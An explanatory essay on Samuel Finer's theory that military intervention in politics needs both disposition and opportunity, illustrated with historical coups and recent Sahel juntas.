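# Motive and Opportunity as the Two Conditions for Military Intervention in Politics

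## Why armies usually obey, and the two conditions for intervention

An army intervenes in politics when it imposes its own policies or people in place of those of the civilian authorities. The best-known form is the coup, in which soldiers or others inside the state illegally seize the government or try to. Armies have also intervened more quietly, by threatening a cabinet or refusing to carry out its orders. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), Samuel Finer tried to explain why this happens in some countries and at some times but not others. He argued that two conditions must hold together: soldiers must want to intervene, and circumstances outside the army must give them an opportunity.

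Finer, a British political scientist, came to these conditions by asking why armies obey civilians, instead of the usual question of why they intervene. An army is better organised than any civilian body in the state and holds nearly all the effective weapons, so its obedience to politicians who have neither advantage needs explaining. Finer thought most observers assumed without much reflection that soldiers naturally obey civilians, and so treated each coup as a passing disturbance. He could find no argument for that assumption. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

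Finer (1915–1993) was the youngest of six children of Romanian Jewish immigrants who ran a market stall in Islington. He served in the Royal Signals for six years, rising to captain, and taught politics at Oxford after the war. He then took the founding chair in politics at Keele, where he wrote *The Man on Horseback*, and later held chairs at Manchester and Oxford. According to The Independent's *Obituary*, he produced many models and typologies but dismissed the idea of a pure science of politics and thought history indispensable for judgement. The book accordingly sorts countries and coups into numbered classes, which it supports with dozens of short historical cases and almost no statistics. He wrote it for the general reader and offered it as a first word on the subject. The Spectator's *Poison Laurel* (1963), an early review, praised it as a "comprehensive and stimulating survey" and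 mentioned recent events in Togo as the latest reminder of its theme.

### What counts as intervention

On page 23 Finer defines military intervention as the armed forces' "constrained substitution" of their own policies or persons for those of the recognised civilian authorities. The word "constrained" excludes persuasion, so a general who talks a minister out of a policy has not intervened unless he used pressure, such as a threat. Because the substitution may concern policies alone, an intervention can leave every minister in office.

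The definition also covers refusal. Finer counts it as constraint when an army fails to act at its government's call, as well as when it acts against its government's wishes. His nearest British example is the Curragh incident of 1914, when most of the cavalry officers serving in Ireland resigned because they did not want to fight the Ulster civilians who opposed Home Rule. Strictly, this was not disobedience, because their commander-in-chief had unwisely offered them the chance to resign, and their leader, General Gough, later told the War Office that he would have taken his brigade to Belfast if ordered. Finer still regards the episode as effective pressure on the British government, which could hardly send troops without their officers.

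Finer grades the ways armies push civilians by how far the soldiers go. The lowest level is influence, the ordinary advice that generals give to ministers. Next come pressure or "blackmail", then displacement, in which the army replaces one set of civilian rulers with a more compliant set, and finally "supplantment", in which it removes the civilian regime and takes its place. Finer lists influence as a level of intervention, but he also calls it legitimate and fully consistent with civilian supremacy. Influence involves no constraint, so only the other three levels meet his own definition of intervention.

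Later scholars have mostly studied coups, a narrower subject than intervention. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Two of their cases show how this definition differs from Finer's concept of intervention. In 1959 military pressure forced out the cabinet of the Argentine president, Arturo Frondizi, but he stayed in office, so Powell and Thyne record no coup. For Finer this is plainly an intervention. In Senegal in 1962 the prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power and failed because he lacked support among the soldiers. Powell and Thyne's definition makes this a coup attempt, but it is hard to call it an intervention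 in Finer's sense, since a civilian initiated it and the army mostly held back.

Statistical research on coups bears on Finer's model, but it leaves out the threats and refusals that he thought just as important and that outsiders find hardest to observe.

### How common it was

Early in 1962, risings failed in Lebanon, Portugal, Turkey and Venezuela, and in March soldiers brought down governments in Burma, Argentina and Syria. To find out whether such a run was exceptional, Finer took the 79 states that were sovereign by 1955, leaving aside the very smallest and China, and checked which had experienced coups since 1917. He reports coups in 32 of the 51 states that existed by 1917 and in 13 of the 28 created between 1917 and 1955.

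His own breakdown on the preceding page does not quite match. It adds up to 31 of the older states and 15 of the newer ones, so he may have written the number of newer states that had suffered coups where he meant the number that had escaped them. The discrepancy barely changes the total, which is 45 or 46 of the 79. It is more of a problem that he refers to coups on one page and to "some form or other of military intervention", usually violent, on the other.

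Newer, more carefully built registers give a similar picture. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which the centre describes as the largest global registry of failed and successful coups, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 were realised coups, 408 were attempts and 281 were conspiracies. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's finding that around half of the world's countries have had a military coup since the 1950s.

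Finer calls military intervention frequent and widespread, and a few pages later he asks why it is the exception rather than the rule. Both descriptions can be true because his count covers more than forty years. The military had intervened at some point in well over half the countries, but when he wrote he could name only about 11 military dictatorships. Even in countries with a history of intervention, the army obeys orders on most days.

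### What an army has, and what it lacks

Finer credits armies with three political advantages: superior organisation, a symbolic standing that stirs emotion, and a near-monopoly of arms. He gives much more space to organisation than to arms, and breaks it down into centralised command, hierarchy, discipline, a communications network and esprit de corps. Armies have these features because they must fight as a single unit, but the same features are useful for taking over a country. Orders travel down one chain from the top. Soldiers must obey a rank, whoever holds it, and face severe penalties if they refuse. Signals systems independent of the civil authorities let scattered garrisons move at the same time.

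Esprit de corps supplies the will that holds all this together. Armies instil it by training recruits in nationalism and by separating them from civilians, with their own housing, uniform and code of conduct. Soldiers can come to see civilians as a different and slightly contemptible people. Finer finds no civilian body that compares. The Catholic Church has hierarchy and discipline, but a lukewarm member can leave without much consequence. Firms and bureaucracies are voluntary too. Only the ruling communist parties come close, and he notes that people called them "lay armies".

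Symbolic standing is the least dependable of the three. People in many countries associate soldiers with courage, self-sacrifice and patriotism, and an army with this reputation can present a seizure of power as a rescue. But Finer notes that the reputation varies. Germans and Japanese held their armies in extraordinary esteem until 1945, while Egyptians despised the military profession until 1952. In France, polite society saw soldiers as vulgar brutes after 1815, but fifty years later middle-class families hoped to marry their daughters to officers.

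Finer weighs two weaknesses against these advantages. The first is that an army lacks the technical ability to administer any but a simple society by itself. It can keep order and run communications in a country of subsistence farmers, where it may even be better equipped than the civil service, but an industrial economy needs far more. Finer's best evidence is the Allied occupation of Germany and Italy after 1945, where the armies had to bring in civilian specialists in law, finance, public health and other fields even though the population cooperated. The officers in Germany could mend a water main but did badly at choosing a suitable mayor, where the occupiers and the Germans might disagree about what "suitable" meant.

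Most military regimes appoint civilians to make up for their administrative weakness. In March 1961 soldiers held 7 of the 16 cabinet posts in Iraq, 3 of 14 in Pakistan and 6 of 18 in Spain, all of which Finer classes as military dictatorships. These figures suggest that administrative weakness limits how soldiers rule more than whether they seize power, since a junta can hire the economists it lacks.

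The other weakness, which Finer thinks is more important, is the lack of a moral title to govern. The first of his two arguments for this, taken from Rousseau, is about stability. If a government's only claim to rule is that it was strong enough to take power, then anyone who becomes stronger has an equally good claim, so the successful plotter in effect invites the next one. Iraq, for example, had six coups between 1936 and 1941. New military rulers therefore hurry to hold a plebiscite, or to announce that they are caretakers preparing elections, because once they have an accepted title they can treat the next conspirators as mere mutineers.

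Niger is a recent example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the elected president in 2023, blaming him for corruption and for losing ground to jihadist insurgents. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani across the capital for several hours in an apparent attempt to remove him, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The article links the attempt to frontline troops' anger at a war that has gone worse under the junta, so Rousseau's logic is at most part of the explanation. Still, Tchiani had justified his coup by promising security, and his failure to provide it left him with little claim to the obedience of other armed men.

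Finer's second argument is that ruling by force alone takes too much effort, which he illustrates with a village schoolmaster. If the schoolmaster has only physical force, he must drive to each house, drag the child out, beat one or two to frighten the others, and then make them all sit and learn while they try to defy him. He will spend nearly all his time rounding up and punishing children and hardly any teaching. If the children instead accept that he has a right to their attendance and that they have a duty to come, he can teach all day and punish only the occasional truant. He is no stronger than before, but his pupils now recognise his authority, by which Finer means a right to command that people acknowledge and a duty to obey that they feel. A government that has tanks but lacks this recognition is in the position of the schoolmaster who has only force, except that it must compel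 a whole country.

How much an army is hurt by lacking a legitimate claim to rule depends on the public. Finer ranks societies by their "political culture", meaning how strongly people are attached to civilian institutions such as parliaments, parties and agreed procedures for handing over power. Where the attachment is strong, as in Britain or the United States, he judges the handicap crippling, because nearly everyone would see military rule as usurpation. Where it is weak, the handicap has not seriously held soldiers back. He even says that this moral barrier is what has kept armies from ruling the whole globe.

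### Disposition and opportunity

The two weaknesses only partly explain why armies usually obey. Both mainly make it hard to govern, and an army that could never run a treasury might still force out a finance minister. They also do not explain why armies hold back in countries where the public would tolerate a coup. Finer warns against imagining soldiers as "everywhere simmering with discontent", and many armies that could intervene have no wish to.

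Finer writes that to intervene, the military must have "both occasion and disposition". By disposition he means a conscious motive joined to a will or desire to act. The motive may be soldiers' belief that they are the guardians of the nation, personal ambition, or corporate interest, meaning the army's institutional interest in its autonomy, budget, privileges and monopoly of arms. Finer holds that a motive is necessary but not enough. Officers can resent a budget cut for years and do nothing. A mood, an emotional state such as wounded pride or a sudden sense that nobody can stop them, turns the motive into a will to act.

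Other beliefs can restrain the will to intervene. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism, by which he meant an officer corps' expertise, social responsibility and corporate loyalty, keeps soldiers out of politics. Finer replied that soldiers must also accept civil supremacy, the principle that politically responsible civilians decide major policy and soldiers obey.

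Opportunity, or "occasion", consists of circumstances outside the army that make intervention feasible. A war or a wave of riots may leave the government abnormally dependent on its troops, or the public may come to admire the army while losing patience with the politicians. Finer thinks the opportunity is greatest when both happen at once. He calls disposition the subjective factor and opportunity the objective one, and he examines the four possible combinations of their presence and absence.

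Iraq illustrates the difference between opportunity and motive. In 1952 rioting overwhelmed the police, and the Regent handed the government to the chief of the general staff, General Mahmud. Martial law, the premiership and command of the army gave him an excellent opportunity to keep power, but he resigned two months later, once order was restored. In July 1958 the prime minister, Nuri es-Said, ordered troops to march through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. Their commanders, who had been conspiring for three years, used the march to seize the key points of the capital and killed the king, the Regent and Nuri.

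Finer argues that Mahmud lacked the disposition to intervene and the later officers had it. That is plausible, but the evidence about Mahmud is thin. Finer writes that "one is told" the general had no political ambitions. The evidence about the men of 1958 is stronger, because they were conspiring well before the opportunity came. A motive can help to explain a coup if there is evidence of it beforehand, but not if an observer infers it afterwards from whether a general took power.

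## The belief that soldiers are the nation's guardians

Soldiers who seize power say that the nation was in danger and only the army could save it, and they seldom mention wanting a bigger budget or resenting a missed promotion. Finer discusses this belief before any other motive and calls it the "manifest destiny" of the soldiers, a phrase he took from President Rómulo Betancourt of Venezuela. Betancourt meant it critically, as the army had thrown out his party in 1948, three years after helping it into office. He wrote that a message of "Messianic intent" had gone out from the chief of staff's office, presenting soldiers as the providential saviours of their countries.

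Finer's longest quotation expressing this belief comes from a civilian, António Salazar, the economics professor who became dictator of Portugal after the army had overthrown the republic. Speaking five years into his rule, Salazar said that the country's politics, administration and economy had decayed together, so the chief problem was to find a fixed point from which recovery could start. He admitted that the army had been neglected and was not all he would like it to be. But he said that it "lives apart from politics", under hierarchy and discipline, and concluded that nothing else in Portugal could have supported the new government. His argument requires an army to be in better order than the rest of the country, but not to be good at governing.

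### Where the belief comes from

Every interest group claims to serve the national interest when it wants something. The claim is more convincing when it comes from an army, for reasons Finer explains on page 33 of *The Man on Horseback*.

An army claims to stand outside party politics. Unlike a church, it exists only because the state created it for its own defence, so an officer can feel that he owes his loyalty to the state and not to the ministers of the day. Rules that keep soldiers out of political parties reinforce this belief. Most governments outside the ideological dictatorships sensibly have such rules, because an army must serve one cabinet after another and party quarrels would wreck its discipline. But Finer adds in a footnote that an army's moral authority is greatest when it can claim to be aloof from politics. The rules therefore also give soldiers a better argument for intervening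 when the parties fail.

The army also symbolizes the nation, its independence and its equality with other countries. Finer remarks that an army is the first thing a new nation creates. He distinguishes this symbolic role from popularity, since even Egypt's despised officers could see themselves as embodying their country.

The nationalist training that builds esprit de corps also encourages soldiers to think that they understand the nation better than the government does. Finer thinks an army would have no fighting spirit without this training, so a government that wants an army able to fight cannot simply stop it.

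Finer says these sentiments are necessary but not sufficient for the belief in a manifest destiny. British and American recruits also learn patriotism, and their armies also symbolise the nation, but neither army has overthrown its government in modern times. Nearly every army has these sentiments, so they cannot explain why only some armies act on them. Finer says one would have to look at the officers' social origins and status, the army's public standing, the ideologies current in its ranks, whether it has recently won or lost a war, and the international situation. He does not rank these factors or say how they combine.

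He admits that we know "little or nothing" about how political ideologies enter an army and spread there. He does observe that ideas need people and books to carry them, and that officers live so closely together that conspiracies form easily among them. Freemasonry linked officers in the Spanish army in 1820. Secret patriotic societies spread through the Japanese army after 1930, although the high command tried to stop junior officers from joining. Argentina had the United Officers' Group in 1943, and Serbia had the "Black Hand" before the First World War.

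The Egyptian network is better documented. Cadets brought the fierce nationalism of their high schools to the Military Academy, where like-minded young men found one another. Gamal Abdel Nasser and his friends graduated in 1938 already intending to "purge" the state, expel foreign troops and reform the army. They later became known as the Free Officers and spread their propaganda in secret until they took power in 1952. A network like this turns a vague sentiment that a whole army shares into a programme held by a few men who trust each other. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the networks on Finer's list are famous mostly for having acted, and officers who talked for years and then retired have left little trace.

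### Ruling the nation or arbitrating within it

Politicised armies tend to use similar words to identify themselves with the nation. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army in the early 1920s, wanted it to become the "purest image of the State", and Juan Perón, the officer who became president of Argentina, called the armed forces "the synthesis of the nation". But armies disagree about what this special position obliges them to do.

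Some officers who see themselves as the nation's guardians conclude that they must govern. General Miguel Primo de Rivera ruled Spain from 1923 to 1925 through a directorate made up entirely of officers. In Japan, some members of the Kodo-ha, an army faction of the early 1930s, wanted a "Showa Restoration", named after the emperor's reign. The industrialists and the political parties, which the officers regarded as the industrialists' tools, would surrender their privileges to the emperor, and the army would rule in his name. The faction's rising in Tokyo in February 1936 failed, and it never carried out this plan.

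Other armies see guardianship as a duty to arbitrate or to veto. Finer compares this role to the *poder moderador*, or moderating power, in Spanish public law. This is a head of state, such as a constitutional monarch, who steps in when the political authorities fall out of balance with each other. An army that sees itself this way stays outside the government but keeps the right to act against it.

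Argentina after 1955 is Finer's main example. The army had helped Perón to power in the 1940s and mostly supported him for ten years. In 1955 it drove him into exile and broke up his party. From then on it claimed a sacred trust to supervise the republic's democratic structure and keep it out of the hands of Peronists and communists. The army would intervene if the voters strayed or elected leaders betrayed their trust. Finer quotes The Times, which found it hard to imagine that providence had appointed some thirty or forty generals to be "the sole judges of what the nation needs".

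Finer nevertheless calls the Argentine forces of this period devoted supporters of the parliamentary regime. That description is generous, because in March 1962 they removed President Frondizi after he had let Peronists stand in elections and win. The generals wanted a parliament, but they also wanted to decide which parties could sit in it. Even when the military acts as an arbiter and governs for only a few days, it can override voters on the question that matters most to them.

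The two kinds of guardian should behave differently once in power. An officer who believes the army ought to rule has no reason to leave, while one who claims only to arbitrate has to return to barracks or contradict himself.

### What armies have taken the national interest to be

An army's belief that it is saving the nation is almost no help in predicting which policies it will favour. Finer objects to the common assumption that soldiers always side with landowners and industrialists. The armies of Portugal, Spain, El Salvador and Honduras did support such oligarchies, but those of Egypt and Iraq attacked them. Finer puts Guatemala in both groups because its army also opposed the oligarchy between 1944 and 1954.

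Armies also differ in their attitudes to parliament. In Peru under General Odría and Venezuela under Pérez Jiménez, the armed forces were bitterly hostile to civil liberties and parliamentary government, and Finer finds the same authoritarian outlook in Pakistan, Sudan and South Korea. He contrasts these cases with Brazil, where the army used force in 1955 to protect an election result.

An officer who believes that soldiers are the nation's guardians thinks he may intervene in politics, but he takes his idea of what to do from elsewhere, often from his class, his region or the army's material interests.

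### Three promises to hand power back

Nearly all military governments say they are temporary. The claim can be plausible, because the civilians they displace have often been holding sham elections. Finer accepts that plotters had considerable justification in Egypt, which had been under martial law since 1939, and in Iraq, where a small oligarchy held the real power behind an electoral façade. But he finds that "singularly few" military governments restore free elections.

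In Egypt, a temporary regime became permanent through a series of postponements. On 23 July 1952, the day of the coup, General Neguib, whom the Free Officers had made their leader, said that his first step would have to be recalling the previous parliament. On 8 August he postponed elections from October to the following February. On 10 December he declared the constitution abrogated and announced a "transitional government" in which the leader of the revolution would hold supreme power. On 18 June 1953 Nasser said that the transition would last three years, though Egyptians would be allowed to choose between a parliamentary and a presidential republic and to elect their president. A power struggle between Nasser and Neguib began on 28 February 1954. The regime had by then decided to hold elections and return to civilian rule, but after Nasser defeated Neguib on 27 March, it shelved that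 decision until the three years ended in 1956.

The officers never announced that they meant to stay. Within about ten months, a delay of four months grew into one of three years. Neguib's original promise also conflicted with what his colleagues wanted, because he had offered to bring back a parliament that belonged to the system they had conspired to remove.

In Turkey, the government of Adnan Menderes harassed the opposition, restricted the press and then banned all political activity. Shortly afterwards, in May 1960, General Cemal Gürsel seized power and arrested the president, Menderes and many of their party's deputies. His proclamation accused a small group of acting against the constitution and promised a temporary administration, a new constitution and free elections. The officers later scheduled the elections for October 1961 and held them on time. Finer rightly says that they kept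 their promise, but they did not leave everything to the voters. They had Menderes hanged a month before the election, and Gürsel became president after it.

Brazil is the clearest case, partly because the general who led the intervention never took power himself. Juscelino Kubitschek won the presidential election of 1955 with João Goulart, a left-wing politician, as his vice-president. A Colonel Mamede called for a military rising to keep them out. The minister of war, General Lott, asked the acting president, Carlos da Luz, to transfer Mamede to another post, and when da Luz refused, Lott resigned. He then seized Rio de Janeiro and deposed da Luz. The two houses of Congress elected the president of the Senate to serve as president until Kubitschek could take office. The authorities soon released everyone they had arrested, and da Luz returned to his seat in Congress.

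One difference between these cases is whom the soldiers blamed. Lott wanted to stop one faction from overturning one election. Gürsel accused a small group, so he could consider his task finished once it was gone. The Free Officers blamed the parties and the whole class that ran them, so their mission had no obvious end. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and an army that shows restraint may soon abandon it. In 1964 the Brazilian army overthrew Goulart, by then president, and stayed in power for 21 years.

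### Telling conviction from pretext

Soldiers' radio statements after a coup are poor evidence of why they acted. Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019), in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, collected plotters' statements after the 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014, and found that the plotters publicly justified 93 per cent of them. (The paper gives the number of unexplained coups as both 7 and 11, but only 7 fits this percentage.) The plotters rarely mentioned a quarrel between the army and the government, although scholars have identified such quarrels as the most common cause of coups. In Bangladesh in 1982, General Ershad acted after the president had decided to reduce the army's authority. In Sierra Leone in 1997, soldiers resented the president's favouritism towards a paramilitary group. In both countries the plotters spoke of democracy and corruption.

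The language plotters use also changes with the audience. Sani Abacha of Nigeria helped to stage a coup in 1985 and justified it by economic mismanagement and unaccountable government. When he staged another in 1993, after the Cold War had ended and foreign governments had begun to condemn coups as undemocratic, he promised "true democracy". Yukawa and colleagues trace both coups to power struggles among senior officers. They also report that appeals to democracy fell from 75 per cent of coups to 44 per cent in the 2010s, as foreign criticism eased, but the last five years of their data include only nine coups, so the drop is based on few cases. The plotters may still have been sincere. An officer can resent a budget cut and also believe that the president is ruining the country, and Finer thinks most motives for intervention are mixed in this way.

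What the Free Officers said before the coup is better evidence of their beliefs. They had talked of purging the state since 1938, long before they had a chance of power or an audience to impress, so it is hard to dismiss their sense of mission as an excuse. The same evidence casts doubt on Neguib's promise. Officers who sincerely believe they are saving the nation may have no intention of giving up power, and the more seriously they take the mission, the less they may trust voters with the result.

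Soldiers who break a promise to give up power were not necessarily lying when they made it. Finer observes that, sincere or not, they commonly "fall in love with the power that has come so easily". Those who keep the promise may do so under pressure. Sudan's Field Marshal Suwar al-Dahab took power in April 1985, pledged to hand it to civilians within a year and did so, but Yukawa and colleagues say that his council held the election because public protests had begun to grow. Outside pressure can have the same effect. In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), Goemans and Marinov found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed their leader durably in power, which supports Finer's "singularly few". After 1990 most led to competitive elections. Officers are unlikely to have become more honest around that time, and Goemans and Marinov attribute much of the change to international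 pressure.

Elections can even serve the soldiers' own purposes. In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) treat them as a way for a coup leader to justify both his rule and how he obtained it. Recent elections in Guinea and Gabon worked this way. Asiedu explains in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* that the courts certified elections that turned military rulers into constitutional presidents without requiring genuine democracy.

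A coup leader's promise to return power to civilians is more credible if it sets a fixed date than if the date depends on conditions the army will judge for itself. It is also more credible if he cannot run for office, since he then gives up power he might have kept. Lott's conduct in 1955 is convincing in this respect because he resigned his post over the dispute and then left the presidency to others.

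### Burkina Faso since 2022

Captain Ibrahim Traoré did not keep his promises to restore security and hold elections in Burkina Faso. He seized power on 30 September 2022, aged 34, from an officer who had staged a coup earlier that year. Jihadist insurgents had put large parts of the country beyond the state's control. According to *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (Firmin, 2026), he promised elections by June 2024, although the junta said that security would come first.

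Shortly before the deadline, national talks approved a new charter, which Traoré signed. TRT World's *Burkina Faso’s military rule to continue for another five years* reported that the charter extended the transition by 60 months from 2 July 2024, permitted an earlier vote only if security allowed it, and let Traoré run for president. Traoré justified his coup by promising to defeat the insurgents, but the charter lets him govern longer without an election if he fails to do so. More than 8,000 people reportedly died in the violence in 2023.

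The junta has since dismantled most of what an election would need. It dissolved the electoral commission and banned the political parties, which it had already suspended (Africanews, *Burkina Faso’s Traoré rejects democracy, extends military rule*, 2026). In April 2026 Traoré told Burkinabè to "forget about the question of democracy". On 20 August his foreign minister received a United Nations envoy and said that elections were not urgent in Burkina Faso or its allies Mali and Niger (Amoussou, *Face à l'envoyée de l'ONU, le Burkina Faso défend la position*, 2026). In November 2026 another West African junta, in Guinea-Bissau, postponed its promised elections until 2028, arguing that a hasty vote would lack credibility (Associated Press, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026).

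In an interview for RFI's *Burkina Faso* (2026), Inoussa Ouédraogo, a Burkinabè newspaper publisher now in exile, called the war Traoré's "pretext to hold onto power for as long as possible". He is a victim of the regime and hardly neutral, but its conduct gives his claim some support. Africanews' *Traoré marks four years in power, following Sankara’s legacy* (2026) describes how the authorities have forcibly recruited journalists, magistrates and civil society figures and sent them to the front. This is easier to explain as punishment of critics than as military necessity.

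Traoré may still believe in his mission. He presents himself as the heir of Thomas Sankara, the army captain who led a revolution in Burkina Faso in the 1980s, and his government has nationalised gold mines and begun a large road-building programme. If he only wanted office, he might have held an early election and won it, as Gabon's ruler did within two years of his coup. In 2022 Traoré spoke as an arbiter who would restore order and then leave, but by 2026 he was openly claiming a right to rule. His public statements do not show whether he changed his mind in between or had intended this from the start.

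## Class, region, the army's own interests and personal ambition

Officers who claim to be saving the nation often want something for a smaller group as well. Finer lists four "sectional" motives: the interests of the officers' class, of their region, of the army as an institution, and of the individual officer. He finds the plea of national interest more suspect as the group gets smaller, and he ranks the officer who intervenes to improve his own career lowest. Motives are usually mixed, so Finer can use the German army as evidence of class interest, institutional interest and personal ambition.

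### Class

A simple class theory holds that an army supports a government whose members come from the same class as its officers and overthrows one from a hostile class. Finer calls this the "most facile" of all theories of intervention, though he thinks class has sometimes been decisive. One of his cases is the Reichswehr, the army of Germany's Weimar Republic.

The Reichswehr had only 4,000 officers at first, and it selected them carefully. Because its officer cadets came from its non-commissioned officers, it chose the latter too, as far as possible, from the sons of aristocrats and of the old military class. In 1921 aristocrats made up 23 per cent of the officer corps, a higher share than in 1913. By one estimate, 95 per cent of the officers recruited around 1930 came from backgrounds that would have been acceptable under the Kaiser.

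These men brought the outlook of the imperial army into a republic whose largest party, the Social Democrats, they detested. They still cooperated with the Republic under Generals von Seeckt and Gröner. But from 1930 General von Schleicher, the army's chief political intriguer, wanted to drive social democracy out of national life. He planned to have President Hindenburg suspend parliament and govern by emergency powers until a new constitution could guarantee victory for the nationalist right. The officers' social background was much the same in both periods, so it explains their dislike of the Republic better than it explains when they turned against it.

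In Japan, class feeling set soldiers against the rich. The most senior officers were conservatives, many from the samurai of the Choshu clan, but by 1927 about a third of junior officers were the sons of small landowners and shopkeepers. Nearly all the ordinary soldiers were peasants. During the Great Depression, the junior officers saw their relatives fall into hardship, and some of their men's families sold daughters to brokers who recruited for city tea rooms and brothels. The officers blamed the *zaibatsu* (great industrial houses such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi), the political parties that the *zaibatsu* financed, and parliament. Their sympathy for the poor therefore turned them against parliamentary government, and they took up the ideas of Kita Ikki, who preached a Japanese kind of national socialism.

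Argentina allows a comparison within one country because its army and navy recruited from different classes. In 1943 most army officers had no connection with the landowners and rich merchants who dominated society, while naval officers did. The army helped Perón to power, but the navy never supported him loyally and played the decisive part in overthrowing him in 1955. Class fits this difference well, but parts of the army also tried to remove Perón in 1945 and helped to do it in 1955. Finer explains this partly by class too, since lower-middle-class officers disliked seeing Perón court the trade unions. That is plausible, but it uses the same social origin to explain why army officers helped Perón to power and why some of them turned against him.

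Finer's main objection to class as a general explanation is that armies change sides faster than societies change. Venezuela's army intervened in favour of the Acción Democrática party in 1945, against it in 1948 and in favour of it again in 1958, though the country's ruling class surely had not changed each time. Iraq's run of coups before 1941 and the Thai army's eight interventions after 1932 raise the same difficulty. Even if a different faction of officers acted on each occasion, the class theory would hold only if the factions came from different classes, and officers also quarrel over rank, region and foreign policy.

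Class is more useful for explaining what soldiers do once they have power. Many of Egypt's Free Officers, including Nasser, a postmaster's son, came from modest families. The Military Academy had opened to recruits like them only in 1936. They resented the *effendis*, the educated class that ruled the country and looked down on them. After taking power in 1952, they destroyed that class's political influence and passed land laws that favoured the peasants.

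### Region

Officers who come mostly from one region, or have close ties to it, may put its interests ahead of the government's orders. The cavalry officers who preferred to resign at the Curragh in 1914 were connected with the Ulster gentry by birth, friendship or residence. Spain's officers came almost entirely from Castile and Andalusia, and they hated Catalan separatism. Officers can also become attached to a region simply by serving there, as many French officers did in Algeria.

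Finer reports that 161 of the 165 Yugoslav generals on active service in 1938 were Serbs. King Alexander had used the army to set aside the constitution illegally in 1929, and it went on to support his centralising, anti-Croat policy and that of his successor, Prince Paul. But the figure dates from nine years after the king's coup, and a government that distrusted Croats would have had reason to promote Serbs in the meantime, so the generals' origins may have been partly a result of the policy. It is also doubtful whether this was military intervention in Finer's sense, since the king gave the orders and the army may not have been imposing a policy of its own.

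Pakistan, where the army took power in 1958, is a better example of an army with its own regional aims. All the officers came from West Pakistan, and many belonged to Punjabi landowning families. They tended to regard the Bengalis of East Pakistan as disloyal and to see their province as almost a colony that needed strong government. Nine years after Finer's book appeared, the army tried to crush the Bengali independence movement, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

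In Venezuela, regional loyalty also helped decide which officer won power. According to Finer, every president from the end of the nineteenth century until 1945 came from the Andes, as did most army officers, and this local patriotism contributed to the coup of 1948. Two members of the resulting junta, Carlos Delgado Chalbaud and Marcos Pérez Jiménez, then competed for the presidency. Chalbaud looked for allies among a small circle of grand families. Pérez Jiménez, himself an Andean, built a following of officers and took advice from politicians and professional men from the Andean state of Táchira. Betancourt said these advisers believed they had been born in "Venezuela's Prussia". Assassins killed Chalbaud in November 1950, and Pérez Jiménez won the contest.

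### The army's corporate interest

Finer considers the wish to protect the army's autonomy one of the most widespread and powerful motives for intervention. In its defensive form, soldiers insist that only they may decide on recruitment, training, numbers and equipment. He compares this to syndicalism, the doctrine that workers should run their own industries. In its aggressive form, they claim the final say over everything that affects the armed forces, which can include foreign policy, the economy, schools and the press. Finer traces both forms to professionalism, because specialists whose task is to win wars want control over whatever might make them lose. Huntington, by contrast, expected professionalism to keep soldiers out of politics.

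Germany's constitution of 1871 left it unclear who controlled the army. The opposition in the Reichstag, the elected parliament, held that the army answered to parliament through the war minister. The generals held that it answered only to the Emperor, who was advised by a personal staff called the military cabinet. In 1874 the generals asked for a permanent rule fixing the army's strength at 1 per cent of the population, which would have ended the Reichstag's control over its size and most of its cost. The Reichstag refused, and a compromise fixed the army's strength for seven years at a time.

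The generals then tried to shift powers from the war minister to bodies that did not answer to the Reichstag. In 1883 the head of the military cabinet and the army's quartermaster-general persuaded the Emperor to dismiss the war minister. In return for their support, the next minister gave the military cabinet control over personnel and allowed the chief of the general staff to see the Emperor without him. By 1900 direct or indirect military pressure had helped force out another war minister, the ministers for foreign affairs and the interior, and two chancellors.

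The generals were better at removing ministers than at getting the policies they wanted. In the 1890s Emperor William II refused to open certain military trials to the public and dismissed his war minister over the dispute, but he eventually signed the new military code. The Reichstag kept some control over the military budget. When General Waldersee tried to build his own foreign intelligence network through the military attachés, Chancellors Bismarck and Caprivi stopped him. Finer argues that much of the German army's apparent "gratuitous itch for political power" was an effort to protect its autonomy. He makes an exception for 1916 to 1918, when the high command dictated much of Germany's policy.

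After the war the army wanted its old position back. Seeckt thought it could best achieve this by staying out of party politics, and in 1923 he wrote that it was immaterial whether he agreed with the government's policies. But he was willing to stay out only as long as politicians did not interfere in the army. He was furious when the government made him revoke measures he had taken against insubordinate Bavarian troops, and he resented the civilian commissioners who investigated the army's part in the Kapp putsch, a failed right-wing coup of 1920.

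Schleicher thought he could use the Nazis' mass following for the army's purposes. His intrigues helped to bring Hitler to power in 1933, and Hitler had him murdered the following year. At first the army gained from the new regime, as Hitler began to rearm Germany and ended the civil courts' jurisdiction over soldiers. The generals refused a commander-in-chief they considered too radical. They also insisted that Hitler eliminate the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, as a rival, and he had its leaders killed in 1934. Then in 1938 he dismissed the war minister and the commander-in-chief and effectively took command himself, ending the autonomy that the army had defended against parliaments for more than sixty years.

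The Japanese army already had secure autonomy between the wars and used it to dominate civilian policy, so leaving an army alone does not always keep it content, even if the German case might suggest that it does. Finer admits that the Japanese army's campaign began with an apparent threat to the services' independence. In 1930 the civilian prime minister, Hamaguchi, who was also temporarily in charge of the navy ministry, accepted a treaty limiting naval strength over the objections of the chief of the naval general staff. Nationalists argued that he had no right to do so, because the supreme command answered to the emperor alone. The army had been forced to accept budget cuts in the 1920s, and it feared that civilians would overrule it next. Its officers believed they were defending their independence, but by 1939 the army effectively controlled national policy.

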